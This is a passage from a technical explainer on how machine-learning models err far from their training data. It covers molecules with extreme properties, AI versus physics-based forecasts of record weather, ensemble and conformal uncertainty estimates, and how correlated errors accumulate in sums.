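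The choice of accuracy measure can reverse the trend. Far from the training sample, the score explained almost none of the variation in white blood cell counts within a group, yet its predictions for individuals became more accurate. This can happen if the trait varies less in distant groups, because the share of variation explained (R-squared) depends on both that variation and the size of the errors.

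### Molecules with extreme properties

Chemists searching for new drugs or materials often want a molecule with better properties than any known one. Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this task, *BOOM*, which defines out-of-distribution by the property to be predicted rather than by the molecule's structure. For each of ten properties, they estimated how common each value is and set aside the molecules with the rarest values, which are mostly the highest and the lowest. In QM9, the larger of their two data sets, these made up 10% of about 134,000 small molecules. They also set aside a random sample of the remaining molecules as an ordinary test set, and trained models on the rest.

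They compared 15 models on properties calculated from quantum mechanics. GotenNet, a graph neural network that uses the three-dimensional arrangement of the atoms, did best on most of the extreme test sets. Even so, its error was on average three times as large on the extreme molecules as on the ordinary ones. The table shows this ratio on six of the properties for GotenNet and, for comparison, a random forest.

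| Property | Error ratio, GotenNet | Error ratio, random forest | R-squared within the extremes, GotenNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibrational energy at absolute zero | 1.2 | 20 | 0.999 |
| Heat capacity | 1.5 | 9.0 | 0.990 |
| Gap between two electron energy levels | 2.6 | 4.4 | 0.03 |
| Heat of formation | 2.9 | 5.7 | 0.95 |
| Density | 5.1 | 7.3 | 0.95 |
| Dipole moment (separation of charge) | 6.8 | 4.3 | 0.11 |

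The last column measures how well predictions correlate with true values among the extreme molecules. It is the average of two R-squared values, one for the molecules with the highest values and one for those with the lowest. Antoniuk and colleagues scored the two ends separately because a model can score well on both together just by telling very high values from very low ones. For density, GotenNet ranked the extreme molecules well even though its errors were five times larger than usual. For the electron gap, it could not rank them well, although its errors grew by a smaller factor.

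Vibrational energy and heat capacity roughly add up over the atoms and bonds of a molecule, which probably makes them easier to extrapolate for a network that also combines contributions from atoms. No model did well on the extremes of the electron gap, the dipole moment or two related energies. Antoniuk and colleagues suspect this is because the inputs describe atoms but not electrons.

For most of the poor models, a plot of predictions against true values was S-shaped, levelling off at both ends. Predictions for extreme molecules were correctly high or low but stayed near the edge of the training range. This can be good enough for a search in which chemists calculate the true property of the most promising candidates and retrain the model on the results. Antoniuk and colleagues cite an earlier study in which three such rounds cut the prediction error by 83%. In their own tests, adding a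 modest number of extreme molecules to the training data improved predictions for seven of the eight QM9 properties.

The researchers tested three chemistry language models, which are pretrained on large collections of molecules written as text and then trained to predict a specific property. Pretraining reduced the error on ordinary molecules by 31%, 35% and 12%, but had a negligible effect on the error for extreme ones. Pretraining a different network on another property helped when the two properties were strongly correlated, and did harm when the correlation was below 0.35.

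The benchmark also includes one property measured in the laboratory, the tendency of a compound to dissolve in fat rather than water. For this property, the model that was most accurate on ordinary compounds had an error 2.3 times as large on extreme ones. This suggests that the problem is not limited to calculated properties, though the data set has only 4,200 compounds.

### Record-breaking weather

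Traditional weather models solve physical equations for the motion of the atmosphere. Newer AI models learn from decades of past weather how the atmosphere usually develops, and they often have smaller average errors. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this advantage extends to weather more extreme than any in the training data. It compares three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

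The heat, cold and wind records come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. A heat record is a temperature above anything in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same calendar month and the same grid cell, a square about 28 kilometres wide at the equator. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land. Many of these belong to the same event, since one heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring cells and on several days.

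Over all weather in 2020, most of the AI models forecast temperature better than HRES, and all of them forecast wind better. For the record-breaking events, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, the time between a forecast and the weather it predicts. The AI models forecast too few records, and their forecasts for record heat were too cool. This underprediction grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record. HRES had the same tendency, but it was much weaker. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models behave as if their predictions had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

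Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion mathematically in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*. They derived a bias, for all models that learn only from data, that grows linearly with the margin by which an event breaks the record. They found this linear pattern in AI models tested on heatwaves and winter storms. But they did not include physics-based models in their comparison, so it cannot show that the pattern is specific to AI.

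### An ideal forecast underpredicts extremes

Two papers from October 2026 dispute the conclusion about extrapolation, partly on the grounds that researchers who select cases by outcome will find underprediction even in the best possible forecast.

Suppose the temperature anomaly on a day is $Y = M + N$, where the forecaster knows $M$ exactly and $N$ is unpredictable noise. The two are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so the ideal forecast is $M$. On days when the anomaly was 4, $M$ and $N$ add up to 4, and because they have the same distribution, each averages 2. The ideal forecast is therefore too low by 2 on average. For days with an outcome of $y$, it is too low by $y/2$ on average, so the underprediction grows linearly as outcomes become more extreme.

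| Days selected | Average forecast | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome was 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Outcome was 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Forecast was 2 | 2 | 2 |

On days with a forecast of 2, the outcome is 2 on average, so the forecast does not mislead someone who relies on it. The bias appears only when we select days by their outcome. With variances $\sigma_M^2$ and $\sigma_N^2$, the ideal forecast is then too low by a fraction $\sigma_N^2/(\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_N^2)$ of the outcome. This bias is small when forecasts are accurate and grows with lead time as more of the weather becomes unpredictable. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version in *Beyond the record*. For a given state of the forecaster's knowledge, raising the threshold for an extreme outcome never reduces an ideal forecast's average underprediction.

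The example also shows why the AI models forecast too few records. The outcome exceeds 3 on 1.7% of days, but the ideal forecast exceeds it on only 0.13%. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, point out that the three AI models were trained to minimize squared error, and that the best forecast by this standard is the average of all the outcomes that could follow. HRES is a single run of a physical model, which produces one possible outcome, including the noise. In the example, such a run would be $M + N'$, where $N'$ is new noise with the same variance, and it would exceed 3 as often as the real outcome does.

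The same contrast should appear between a single run of a physics-based model and the average of many runs. *Evaluating the skill of AI and physics-based models* compared AI forecasts of storms that hit Britain in February 2020 with the average of a physics-based ensemble. Both tended to underestimate the storms' intensity, particularly more than five to seven days ahead.

But this doesn't explain why HRES had smaller errors on the records. In the example, $N'$ is independent of what happened, so it averages zero on the selected days too. The single run is therefore also too low by $y/2$ on average, and its errors are more scattered than the ideal forecast's. Wessel and colleagues argue that selecting observed records favours a single run. They report that HRES was above the average of the physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of record cases, whereas independent noise would put it above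 in only half. HRES must therefore have another advantage on records, such as its finer resolution or a closer relation to the data used to check it.

### The data used as the truth

Researchers usually check AI models trained on ERA5 against ERA5, and HRES against its own starting conditions, a data set called HRES-fc0. Zhang and colleagues followed this practice, but took the records in their main comparison from ERA5. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the test for 2020 on a coarser grid, only 2,548 of the 7,754 heat records in ERA5 were also records in HRES-fc0. Some of the highest values in ERA5 are high because of errors in ERA5 itself, so selecting them puts forecasts checked against ERA5 at a disadvantage. The disadvantage is smaller for forecasts checked against another data set.

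Van Velthoven and colleagues then checked all the models against the same data. The table gives the root mean squared errors of two-day forecasts for the records in ERA5, in degrees Celsius for heat and metres per second for wind.

| Records | Checked against | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Heat | HRES-fc0 | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
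| Wind | ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Wind | HRES-fc0 | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

For heat and cold, the ranking depends on which data set is treated as the truth. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on observed records whichever data set the researchers used.

Zhang and colleagues had anticipated both objections. They compared HRES with a version of GraphCast that its developers had tuned on HRES-fc0, and checked both against that data set. HRES still forecast records better, even when they selected only cases in which both models had forecast a record, which avoids the effect in the example. When Van Velthoven and colleagues made a similar selection with models trained on ERA5, the ranking for heat again depended on the reference data set, and the AI models forecast wind records better when checked against ERA5. The evidence that these AI models extrapolate poorly is thus weak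 for temperature and stronger for wind, though even for wind it depends on how one selects the cases.

### Forecasts that give probabilities

A fairer test scores probability forecasts on all days, whether or not a record occurred. Weather forecasters produce these probabilities from an ensemble of model runs, often by running one model from slightly different starting conditions. If 10 of 50 runs exceed the old record, the forecast probability of a record is 20%. The Brier score is the squared difference between this probability and the outcome (1 if a record occurred, 0 if not), so it penalizes both missed records and false alarms. A related score, the threshold-weighted CRPS, also accounts for how far the weather exceeded the old record.

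Van Velthoven and colleagues used the second score to compare four AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble for 2022. The table shows how much lower (better) the AI models' scores were than the physics-based ensemble's when checked against ERA5. The last column is for thresholds two standard deviations beyond the old record. The standard deviation here measures how much a month's most extreme value varies from year to year.

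| Variable | Lead time | At the old record | Two standard deviations beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 2 days | 18 to 34% | 55 to 62% |
| Heat | 10 days | 2 to 10% | 26 to 46% |
| Cold | 2 days | 34 to 41% | 20 to 42% |
| Cold | 10 days | 9 to 17% | positive for three models, −4% for U-Cast |
| Wind | 2 days | 16 to 19% for three models, −29% for GenCast-mini | positive for three models, −37% for GenCast-mini |
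| Wind | 10 days | positive for three models, negative for GenCast-mini | positive for ArchesWeatherGen, −5% for U-Cast and WeatherNext 2, negative for GenCast-mini |

The AI models' advantage over the physics-based ensemble shrank with lead time for all three variables. This was clearest for wind far beyond the old record, where only ArchesWeatherGen still did better than the ensemble at ten days. GenCast-mini, a scaled-down model, was worse than the ensemble at forecasting wind records throughout.

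The AI models' large advantage for extreme heat is uncertain, partly because only 28 combinations of grid cell and time in 2022 exceeded the old heat record by two standard deviations, and some may belong to the same heatwave. At a lead time of two days, the physics-based ensemble forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5, so much of the AI models' advantage came from fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases alone, WeatherNext 2 scored 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble, but this comparison again selects cases by outcome, so it cannot show which forecast is better. Measured against HRES-fc0, the three models trained only on ERA5 were generally worse than the physics-based ensemble at the old heat record, but mostly better far beyond it.

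Wessel and colleagues tested two AI ensembles on heat in 2022, using a finer grid and starting conditions from the European Centre's own analyses. They checked the forecasts against HRES-fc0. For heat records three days ahead, the AI models' Brier scores were 21% and 24% better than those of the physics-based ensemble. A standard statistical correction improved the physics-based ensemble's score by 14%. For heat extremes generally, the AI models' advantage fell from about 30% at half a day ahead to between 14% and 18% at five days.

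The physics-based ensemble also missed more records. Depending on lead time, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than all its members, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI models. But the statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share to between 9% and 16%, so it missed records mostly because it was too cool or too narrow, which is fairly simple to fix.

Rankings in this study also depended on the reference data. Against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had better Brier scores for records at some lead times, so Wessel and colleagues also used measurements from 5,778 weather stations. Against the station data, the AI models' Brier scores for records were 7% and 10% better at three days, and 16% and 19% better at three and a half days. The later lead time falls in the daytime over most land, when the AI models had a larger advantage. The station results cover a single year,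 but they are probably the best evidence that AI models can forecast record heat at least as well as physical models.

### Distant inputs and extreme outcomes

A heat record is an extreme outcome, but the input to the forecast is the state of the atmosphere several days earlier, which may be quite ordinary. Conversely, a person whose DNA is far from the training sample may be of average height. Error that grows as outcomes become more extreme is therefore not evidence that error grows with the input's distance from the training data.

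In 2024 Dubai had more rain than at any time in the training data for that region, yet GraphCast forecast the event well. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* suggests that the model had learned from similar storms in other regions. The study also examined five storms elsewhere with about 90 to 100 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, less than the 126 millimetres of the most extreme comparable storm in the training data. GraphCast underestimated all five, and for a storm in Florida its five-day forecast peaked near 60 millimetres. An inability to predict more rain than the training maximum cannot explain these errors. The researchers chose the five storms by their observed rainfall, so even a good forecast would be expected to underestimate them somewhat.

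The chemistry benchmark also selects by outcome, but the selection effect is too small to explain the results. GotenNet had an R-squared of 0.93 for the dipole moments of ordinary molecules, so it left about 7% of the variation unexplained. If dipole moments are normally distributed and the model is as good for extreme molecules as for ordinary ones, the selection effect lowers the prediction for a molecule three standard deviations above average by 7% of that distance, or 0.21 standard deviations. This raises the typical error from 0.27 to 0.33 standard deviations, an increase of about a quarter. In the benchmark, the error for extreme molecules was 6.8 times the error for ordinary ones, so most of the increase must come from a failure to extrapolate.

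Whether those molecules also have unusual structures depends on the property, and Antoniuk and colleagues did not measure how far the inputs were from the training data. A chemist would need that distance as a warning before trusting a prediction, because the true property is not yet known. A weather forecaster likewise knows the current state of the atmosphere and the forecast, but not whether a record will follow. The forecaster can still check whether past records occurred as often as the forecasts implied. Wessel and colleagues found that, at a lead time of three days, heat records occurred 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext 2 had forecast and 1.48 times as often as the physics-based ensemble had forecast.

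## Why large errors far from the data go unnoticed

A weather forecaster finds out within days how wrong a forecast was, but a chemist who screens a million candidate molecules will measure only a few of them and has to judge the other predictions without knowing the true values. The usual checks are the model's error on held-out data, the disagreement within an ensemble, the width of a prediction interval and the distance from the training data, but all of them can look normal when a prediction is badly wrong.

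### Held-out error

Held-out cases come from the training distribution, so they rarely include the inputs on which a model does worst. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained image classifiers to detect tumours in tissue samples from several hospitals, then tested them on samples from another hospital, which stained and photographed its samples differently. Models with 95% accuracy on held-out samples from the training hospitals had accuracies from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation.

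The tumour classifiers were an exception in that study, which covered more than 3,000 trained models. For most of the shifts that Miller and colleagues examined, a model's accuracy before the shift predicted its accuracy afterwards very well. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other on a probit scale, the models fell close to a straight line. This scale converts an accuracy into the number of standard deviations from the mean at which the cumulative normal distribution reaches that value (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2). Linear fits had an R-squared of 0.996 for a newly collected test set of ImageNet photographs and 0.98 for satellite images from later years. For wildlife photographs from new camera locations, R-squared was 0.88 for models pretrained on ImageNet and 0.54 for models trained from scratch.

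Accuracy can fall even when models lie perfectly on the line. If a shift lowers every model by 0.5 on the probit scale, a model with 95% accuracy drops to 87% and one with 90% drops to 78%. The first model is still the better choice, but its user cannot calculate the 87% without knowing the line, and finding the line normally takes labelled data from the new setting. *Agreement-on-the-Line*, by Baek, Jiang and colleagues, makes this point and proposes using the agreement between networks instead of labelled data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods that predict accuracy after a shift. Most ranked models well when the shift was an artificial corruption of the images, but generally failed on natural shifts.

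### A dispute over the straight line

Researchers disagree about how far the linear trend extends. Many had taken it as evidence that spurious correlations, which are patterns that help in the training data but mislead elsewhere, are rare in practice. An example is a link between daylight and a particular animal in photographs from one site. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the trend reflects the choice of test sets. They derive the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious correlations, and show that the trend disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading test sets still produce the trend, so they are poor tests of whether a model relies on spurious correlations.

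Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that the trend can also hide failures within a single test set. Suppose one model gets 80% right on the easier 60% of new cases and 60% right on the rest, for 72% overall. A second model gets 95% and 50%, for 77% overall. The second model looks more robust, although it does worse on the harder 40% of cases.

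To look for such groups, the researchers trained hundreds or thousands of models per data set and recorded which of the new cases each model got right. They then searched by computer for a subset of these cases on which models with higher held-out accuracy did worse, and checked the result on models not used in the search.

| Task | Cases in the new setting | Largest subset with a clearly negative correlation |
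|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| Tumours, one of two new hospitals | 146,722 | 60,000 |
| Toxic online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 |

For chest X-rays, the correlation between accuracy before and after the shift was 0.86 over all cases but −0.60 within the subset. The correlation was near zero on the most misclassified cases, so the subsets were not just the hardest cases. Selecting the images furthest from the training data in a learned representation did not identify the subsets either, since the correlation on those images was often positive.

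The linear trend still holds for averages. Someone whose cases have the same mix as the full test set would still do well to choose the model with the highest held-out accuracy, but a hospital whose patients are mostly like those in the X-ray subset would not. The search needs labels from the new setting, so a user cannot rely on it for advance warning. It also selects cases by the very pattern it is meant to find, and the size of the subset varied greatly between data sets.

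Nearly all this evidence concerns classifiers. For regression, the protein models described earlier are a reason for caution, because they scored nearly equally on familiar proteins but very differently on bigger ones.

### Ensembles that agree and are wrong

Suppose an ensemble has $M$ members that share a bias $b$ at some input, and their individual deviations are independent with variance $v$. The expected squared error of their average, apart from noise, is

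$$b^2 + \frac{v}{M}.$$

The spread of the members' predictions estimates only $v$. Adding members makes the average steadier but does not change $b$. If straight lines were fitted to samples of the slightly curved relation in an earlier section, their predictions at $x = 10$ would have a spread of about 0.17, but all of them would be wrong by about 10.

A shared bias can come from a model form that cannot represent the true relation, from a gap in the data, or from the training method. *Position* (2025) shows that regularization, which keeps a network's fit simple, can distort uncertainty estimates even when the network could represent the true relation exactly. The paper also argues that each common method of estimating uncertainty captures only part of the variance. For example, networks that differ only in their random starting values all learn from the same sample, so their spread does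 not show how much the predictions would change with a different sample.

Researchers have tested ensembles extensively on interatomic potentials, models that replace slow quantum-mechanical calculations in simulations by predicting the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom from their positions. In *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, Kahle and Zipoli (2021) compared predicted uncertainties with actual errors on unfamiliar arrangements of atoms in four case studies, including liquid water and an aluminium surface, and found that the predicted uncertainties were often too small. *On the Uncertainty Estimates of Equivariant-Neural-Network-Ensembles Interatomic Potentials* (2023) reports a test of 30 networks on silicon. For liquid silicon, the errors were reasonably consistent with the uncertainties. For three solid forms, the uncertainty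 varied widely as the researchers changed the volume of the crystal, while the error stayed large and almost constant, as one would expect if the networks shared a bias.

A common remedy is to multiply the spread by a constant so that it matches the errors on held-out data. Grasselli, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling*, give the constant as the square root of

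$$\alpha^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{r_i^2}{\sigma_i^2},$$

where $r_i$ is the residual and $\sigma_i$ the spread for held-out case $i$ (small ensembles need a correction). If the errors are typically twice the spread on familiar inputs, the constant is 2. On an unfamiliar input with a spread of 5 and an error of 40, the corrected uncertainty is 10, still only a quarter of the error. Kahle and Zipoli found that each combination of material and network needs its own constant.

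The standard uncertainty formulas for single models have a different weakness, which is that they hardly depend on the training outputs except through a constant factor. Grasselli and colleagues show that the formulas for linear regression, Gaussian processes and neural networks all amount to this constant times a squared Mahalanobis distance in the model's features. The formulas therefore rank cases by uncertainty in the same order for any two properties predicted from the same features, even if one property is much harder to extrapolate than the other.

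Ensembles remain a reasonable choice despite these failures. *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials* (2023) compares them with three methods that need less computation, on tasks ranging from familiar molecules to silica glass. Overall, ensembles generalized better and kept simulations more stable, though no method was best on every task.

### Intervals from past residuals

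Conformal prediction uses the residuals of past cases to build an interval that contains the true value at a guaranteed rate. Suppose a modeller sorts the residuals of 99 held-out houses by size, ignoring sign, and the 90th smallest is $30,000. The interval for a new house is then its predicted price plus or minus $30,000. If the new house comes from the same distribution as the 99, its residual is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 houses. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, which would put the price inside the interval.

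The argument holds for any model, because a poor model gets wide intervals. But the guarantee depends on the new case coming from the same distribution as the old ones. In the second city from the first section, the interval would be no wider than in the first city. The residuals of the four houses there were between $90,000 and $130,000, so all four prices would fall outside the interval.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced a remedy for cases where the inputs change but their relation to the output does not. The method weights each past residual by how probable its input is in the new data relative to the old, the same ratio that modellers use to reweight training data. It weights the new case the same way and treats its unknown residual as infinite. The half-width of a 90% interval is then the smallest value for which residuals up to that size carry at least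 90% of the total weight.

Suppose again that houses above 150 square metres make up 10% of sales in the first city and 40% in the second. Suppose also that, in both cities, residuals are spread evenly in size between 0 and $20,000 for smaller houses and between 0 and $60,000 for larger ones. Ordinary conformal prediction in the first city gives a half-width of about $19,300. In the second city, this interval would contain the true price only 71% of the time. Weights of 4 for large houses and two-thirds for small ones raise the half-width to about $45,000 and return coverage to 90%, if there are enough past sales for the new house's own weight to be negligible.

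The correction has a cost, because a few heavily weighted cases now determine the width. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes a common rule of thumb for the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative,

$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the example with 100 past sales, $\hat n$ is 50, so coverage varies more from one set of past sales to another than it would if all 100 sales had equal weight.

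If the two distributions overlap too little, the method can give infinitely wide intervals. The weights of the 100 past sales add up to 100. If a kind of house is more than about 11 times as common in the second city as in the first, a new house of that kind has over a tenth of the total weight. The known residuals then have less than 90% of the weight, so the 90% interval is infinitely wide. Outside the support of the training distribution, reweighting residuals fails for the same reason as reweighting training data.

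An infinite interval at least warns the user. But modellers often have to estimate the weights from samples of old and new inputs, and an estimate that smooths over a gap in the old data can produce a finite interval that no data support. Reweighting also doesn't correct for a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. If the same houses cost $100,000 more in the second city, all the weights are equal and the interval doesn't change.

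### A dissimilarity score tested as a warning

The kernel-density score of Schultz and colleagues depends only on where an input lies relative to the training data, not on residuals or disagreement. It runs from 0 where the training data are most crowded to 1 where no training point is nearby. They rescale the features first, and an automatic procedure sets what counts as nearby based on the distances between neighbouring training points.

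To use the score as a warning, a modeller needs a threshold, and to choose one, needs examples of inputs that are in and out of the model's domain. No definition of the domain is obviously the right one, so Schultz and colleagues tried four:

- **Chemistry.** A material is in the domain if experts would consider it similar to the training materials. For a model trained on steels, copper and aluminium alloys are outside.
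- **Single residuals.** A case is in the domain if its absolute residual is smaller than the mean absolute deviation of the training outputs, roughly the error from always predicting the average.
- **Residuals of groups.** A group of cases with similar scores is in the domain if its RMSE is smaller than the standard deviation of the training outputs.
- **Quality of the uncertainty estimates.** A group is in the domain if its residuals, divided by their estimated uncertainties, are closer to a standard normal distribution than they would be for a model that always gives the training average and standard deviation.

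The uncertainty estimates came from ensembles, with a correction fitted on held-out data. Schultz and colleagues sorted the data into clusters of similar inputs and left out one cluster at a time to get unfamiliar cases with known outputs. They also left out random subsets to get familiar cases. They then pooled all the left-out cases and divided them into ten groups by score.

For each test they chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted cases that are in the domain) and recall (the share of in-domain cases that the threshold accepts). A perfect threshold has an F1 score of 1.

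| Definition of the domain | Range of F1 scores | Tests above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.71 to 1.00 | 6 of 6 |
| Single residuals | 0.65 to 0.95 | 18 of 20 |
| Residuals of groups | 0.76 to 1.00 | 20 of 20 |
| Quality of the uncertainty estimates | 0 to 1.00 | 11 of 20 |

The group results are the strongest, with perfect separation in 16 of 20 tests. They are also somewhat inflated, because Schultz and colleagues chose each threshold on the same ten groups they used to judge it, which they acknowledge risks overfitting.

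The F1 scores for single residuals are misleadingly high. In seven of the 20 tests, recall was 1.00 and precision equalled the share of cases that were in the domain, so the threshold rejected almost no cases. If 62% of cases are in the domain, accepting every case gives an F1 score of 0.77. The dissimilarity score was still informative in every one of these tests, since precision averaged over all possible thresholds was 0.08 to 0.48 higher than when accepting every case.

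The errors in the ensembles' uncertainty estimates generally grew with the score, as the residuals did. The uncertainty estimates therefore tended to be less reliable far from the training data, where the predictions were also worse. Some groups had small residuals but poor uncertainty estimates, so a model's uncertainty estimates can be unreliable even where its predictions are accurate. The score predicted the quality of the uncertainty estimates less well than it predicted residuals, and in two of the 20 tests it did slightly worse than accepting everything.

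A modeller who wants to accept few bad predictions may have to reject many good ones. In one of the data sets, on how easily an impurity atom moves through a metal, the threshold had to be 0.45 for 95% of the accepted materials to be chemically similar to the training set. That threshold rejected four-fifths of the similar materials. The threshold with the best F1 score accepted 80% of the similar materials, but only 64% of the materials it accepted were similar.

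All three numerical definitions set a low standard, since a prediction only has to be better than an average or a crude guess. Schultz and colleagues tested stricter limits on single residuals, using synthetic data and a random forest. The threshold still had a precision of 0.97 when the limit was a quarter of its original value, but only 0.19 when it was a hundredth. The score can help exclude useless predictions, but it can't identify the very accurate ones.

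The method also fails if the model has learned nothing, if the uncertainty estimates are poor everywhere, or if the data do not fall into distinct clusters. Without distinct clusters, leaving one out does not produce the unfamiliar inputs needed to set a threshold. Irrelevant features also weaken the method. F1 scores were about 0.09 higher with 25 or 50 features than with larger sets of up to 1,000.

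### One threshold for systems of different sizes

A simulation of a material may contain thousands or millions of atoms, each with its own uncertainty. Researchers usually decide whether to trust the whole simulation by comparing the mean or maximum uncertainty with a fixed threshold. In *Does System Size Matter in Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials?*, Lortaraprasert, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2026) tested whether either number means the same thing in small and large systems.

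Averaging a model's uncertainty over all atoms hides local faults. Suppose the uncertainty is 1 for an ordinary atom and 20 for each of the ten neighbours of a missing atom. The mean is then 2.9 in a crystal of 100 atoms but 1.02 in one of 10,000, almost the same as the value of 1 for a perfect crystal.

The maximum has the opposite problem, because a larger system has more chances to produce an extreme value. Suppose the uncertainties of the atoms in a perfect crystal are independent and normally distributed, and an alarm goes off if any of them is more than 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. This happens 2% of the time in a crystal of 100 atoms and 90% of the time in one of 10,000. Raising the threshold to about 4.6 standard deviations brings the larger crystal's rate down to 2%, but the alarm then misses a fault whose highest uncertainty is only 4 standard deviations above the mean.

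Lortaraprasert and colleagues found both effects in ensembles of five networks. They trained each ensemble on one material, then tested it on larger samples of that material and on an unfamiliar material. In a nickel-aluminium crystal with one atom missing, the mean uncertainty fell towards that of the intact crystal as the sample grew. The maximum uncertainty stayed roughly level for the crystal with the missing atom but rose with sample size for every familiar material. The mean did distinguish the unfamiliar material when the whole sample was unfamiliar, as with liquid water for networks trained on ice.

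The researchers conclude that the gap between small unfamiliar systems and large familiar ones disappears, but their detailed results are less uniform. For one pair of compounds, the two ranges did not overlap at any size tested. In an appendix that uses a different uncertainty measure, they describe the gap for the nickel-aluminium crystal as narrowing but not closing. A fixed threshold is unreliable in either case, because a value that indicates a fault in a small crystal may be normal or nearly normal in a large one.

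Intermediate choices did not solve the problem. The 80th and 90th percentiles of the atoms' uncertainties no longer revealed the missing atom once the system reached 256 atoms, and the 95th and 99th no longer did at about 1,000 to 2,000. The researchers also trained a network to convert each uncertainty to its equivalent in a system of 100 atoms. This conversion removed most of the rise in uncertainty for intact crystals, but it also lowered the values for faulty ones, so the gap between them shrank.

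The high maximum uncertainty in large familiar systems reflected real errors. In ice and water, the most uncertain atoms of larger samples had more unusual surroundings and larger force errors. Many automated procedures add such samples to the training data, but when Lortaraprasert and colleagues added intact crystals of 500 atoms to a training set that stopped at 256, the maximum uncertainty for intact crystals barely changed. Adding small crystals with a missing atom lowered the maximum for faulty crystals by about a hundred times as much, and closed most of the gap between faulty and intact crystals.

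A likely reason is that training minimizes an average over all atoms, so a few badly predicted atoms among 500 have little influence. The same pattern appeared in the other materials, though the gap did not close completely there. However, the retraining experiment measured how much the networks' predictions disagreed, not how wrong they were. It shows that the predictions for faulty crystals came to agree, which is weaker evidence than a fall in error would be.

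### What an alarm can guarantee

A warning system can guarantee a low rate of alarms on familiar inputs. If a modeller computes a score for 999 held-out cases and sets the alarm threshold at the tenth highest, a new case from the same distribution has at most a 1% chance of exceeding it, by the same ranking argument as in conformal prediction. The guarantee holds for any score, even a random number, so it doesn't show that the alarm detects anything.

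No such guarantee exists for the share of bad predictions that the alarm will catch, because training data do not determine the true relation for inputs unlike those they contain. Leaving out clusters, as Schultz and colleagues did, gives an estimate of that share for new inputs that differ from the training data in the way the clusters differed from each other. A house with a moat may differ in a way that the features don't include, and no threshold on those features will detect it.

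The modeller can get a guarantee for the new setting by measuring outcomes there. If 59 randomly chosen new cases all fall within their stated margins of error, the modeller can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of cases in that setting fall outside theirs, because a failure rate of 5% or more would produce 59 successes in a row less than 5% of the time. Large errors take fewer measurements to find. In the second city, the first four sales would have shown that the model's predictions were about $100,000 too low.

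## How errors combine when predicted parts are added

In the first city, the price formula was wrong by 3% to 9% on each of the four houses but by only 1.8% on their total, because some predictions were too high and others too low. In the second city, it was wrong by 22% to 32% on each house and by 28% on the total, because the errors were all in the same direction. The average error per house was seven times as large in the second city as in the first ($105,000 instead of $15,000), while the error of the total was 21 times as large ($420,000 instead of $20,000).

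### The error of a sum

Suppose a total has $n$ parts, and split the residual of each part into a bias $b_i$ and a random error $e_i$ that averages to zero. The residual of the total is then

$$\sum_i r_i = \sum_i b_i + \sum_i e_i,$$

so the biases simply add up. To find the typical size of the second sum, assume that every random error has the standard deviation $\sigma$ and that every pair of errors has the correlation $\rho$. Squaring the sum gives $n$ squared errors, which average $\sigma^2$ each, and $n(n-1)$ products of two different errors, which average $\rho\sigma^2$ each. The expected squared error of the total is therefore

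$$\Big(\sum_i b_i\Big)^2 + n\sigma^2\big(1 + (n-1)\rho\big).$$

The table applies this to parts that each have a true size of 1 and a random error of 0.1. It gives the root mean squared error of the total as a percentage of the true total.

| Errors of the parts | 1 part | 100 parts | 10,000 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, no bias | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Correlation of 0.1, no bias | 10% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
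| Correlation of 1, no bias | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Independent, with a bias of 0.3 in every part | 32% | 30% | 30% |

A correlation of 0.1 between the errors of different parts more than triples the typical error of a total of 100 parts, compared with uncorrelated errors, even though knowing one part's error would explain only 1% of the variance in another's. The effect is large because the square of the total error contains 9,900 products of different errors and only 100 squared errors. With this correlation, the errors of 100 parts average out about as well as those of nine independent parts, and no number of parts does better than ten independent ones.

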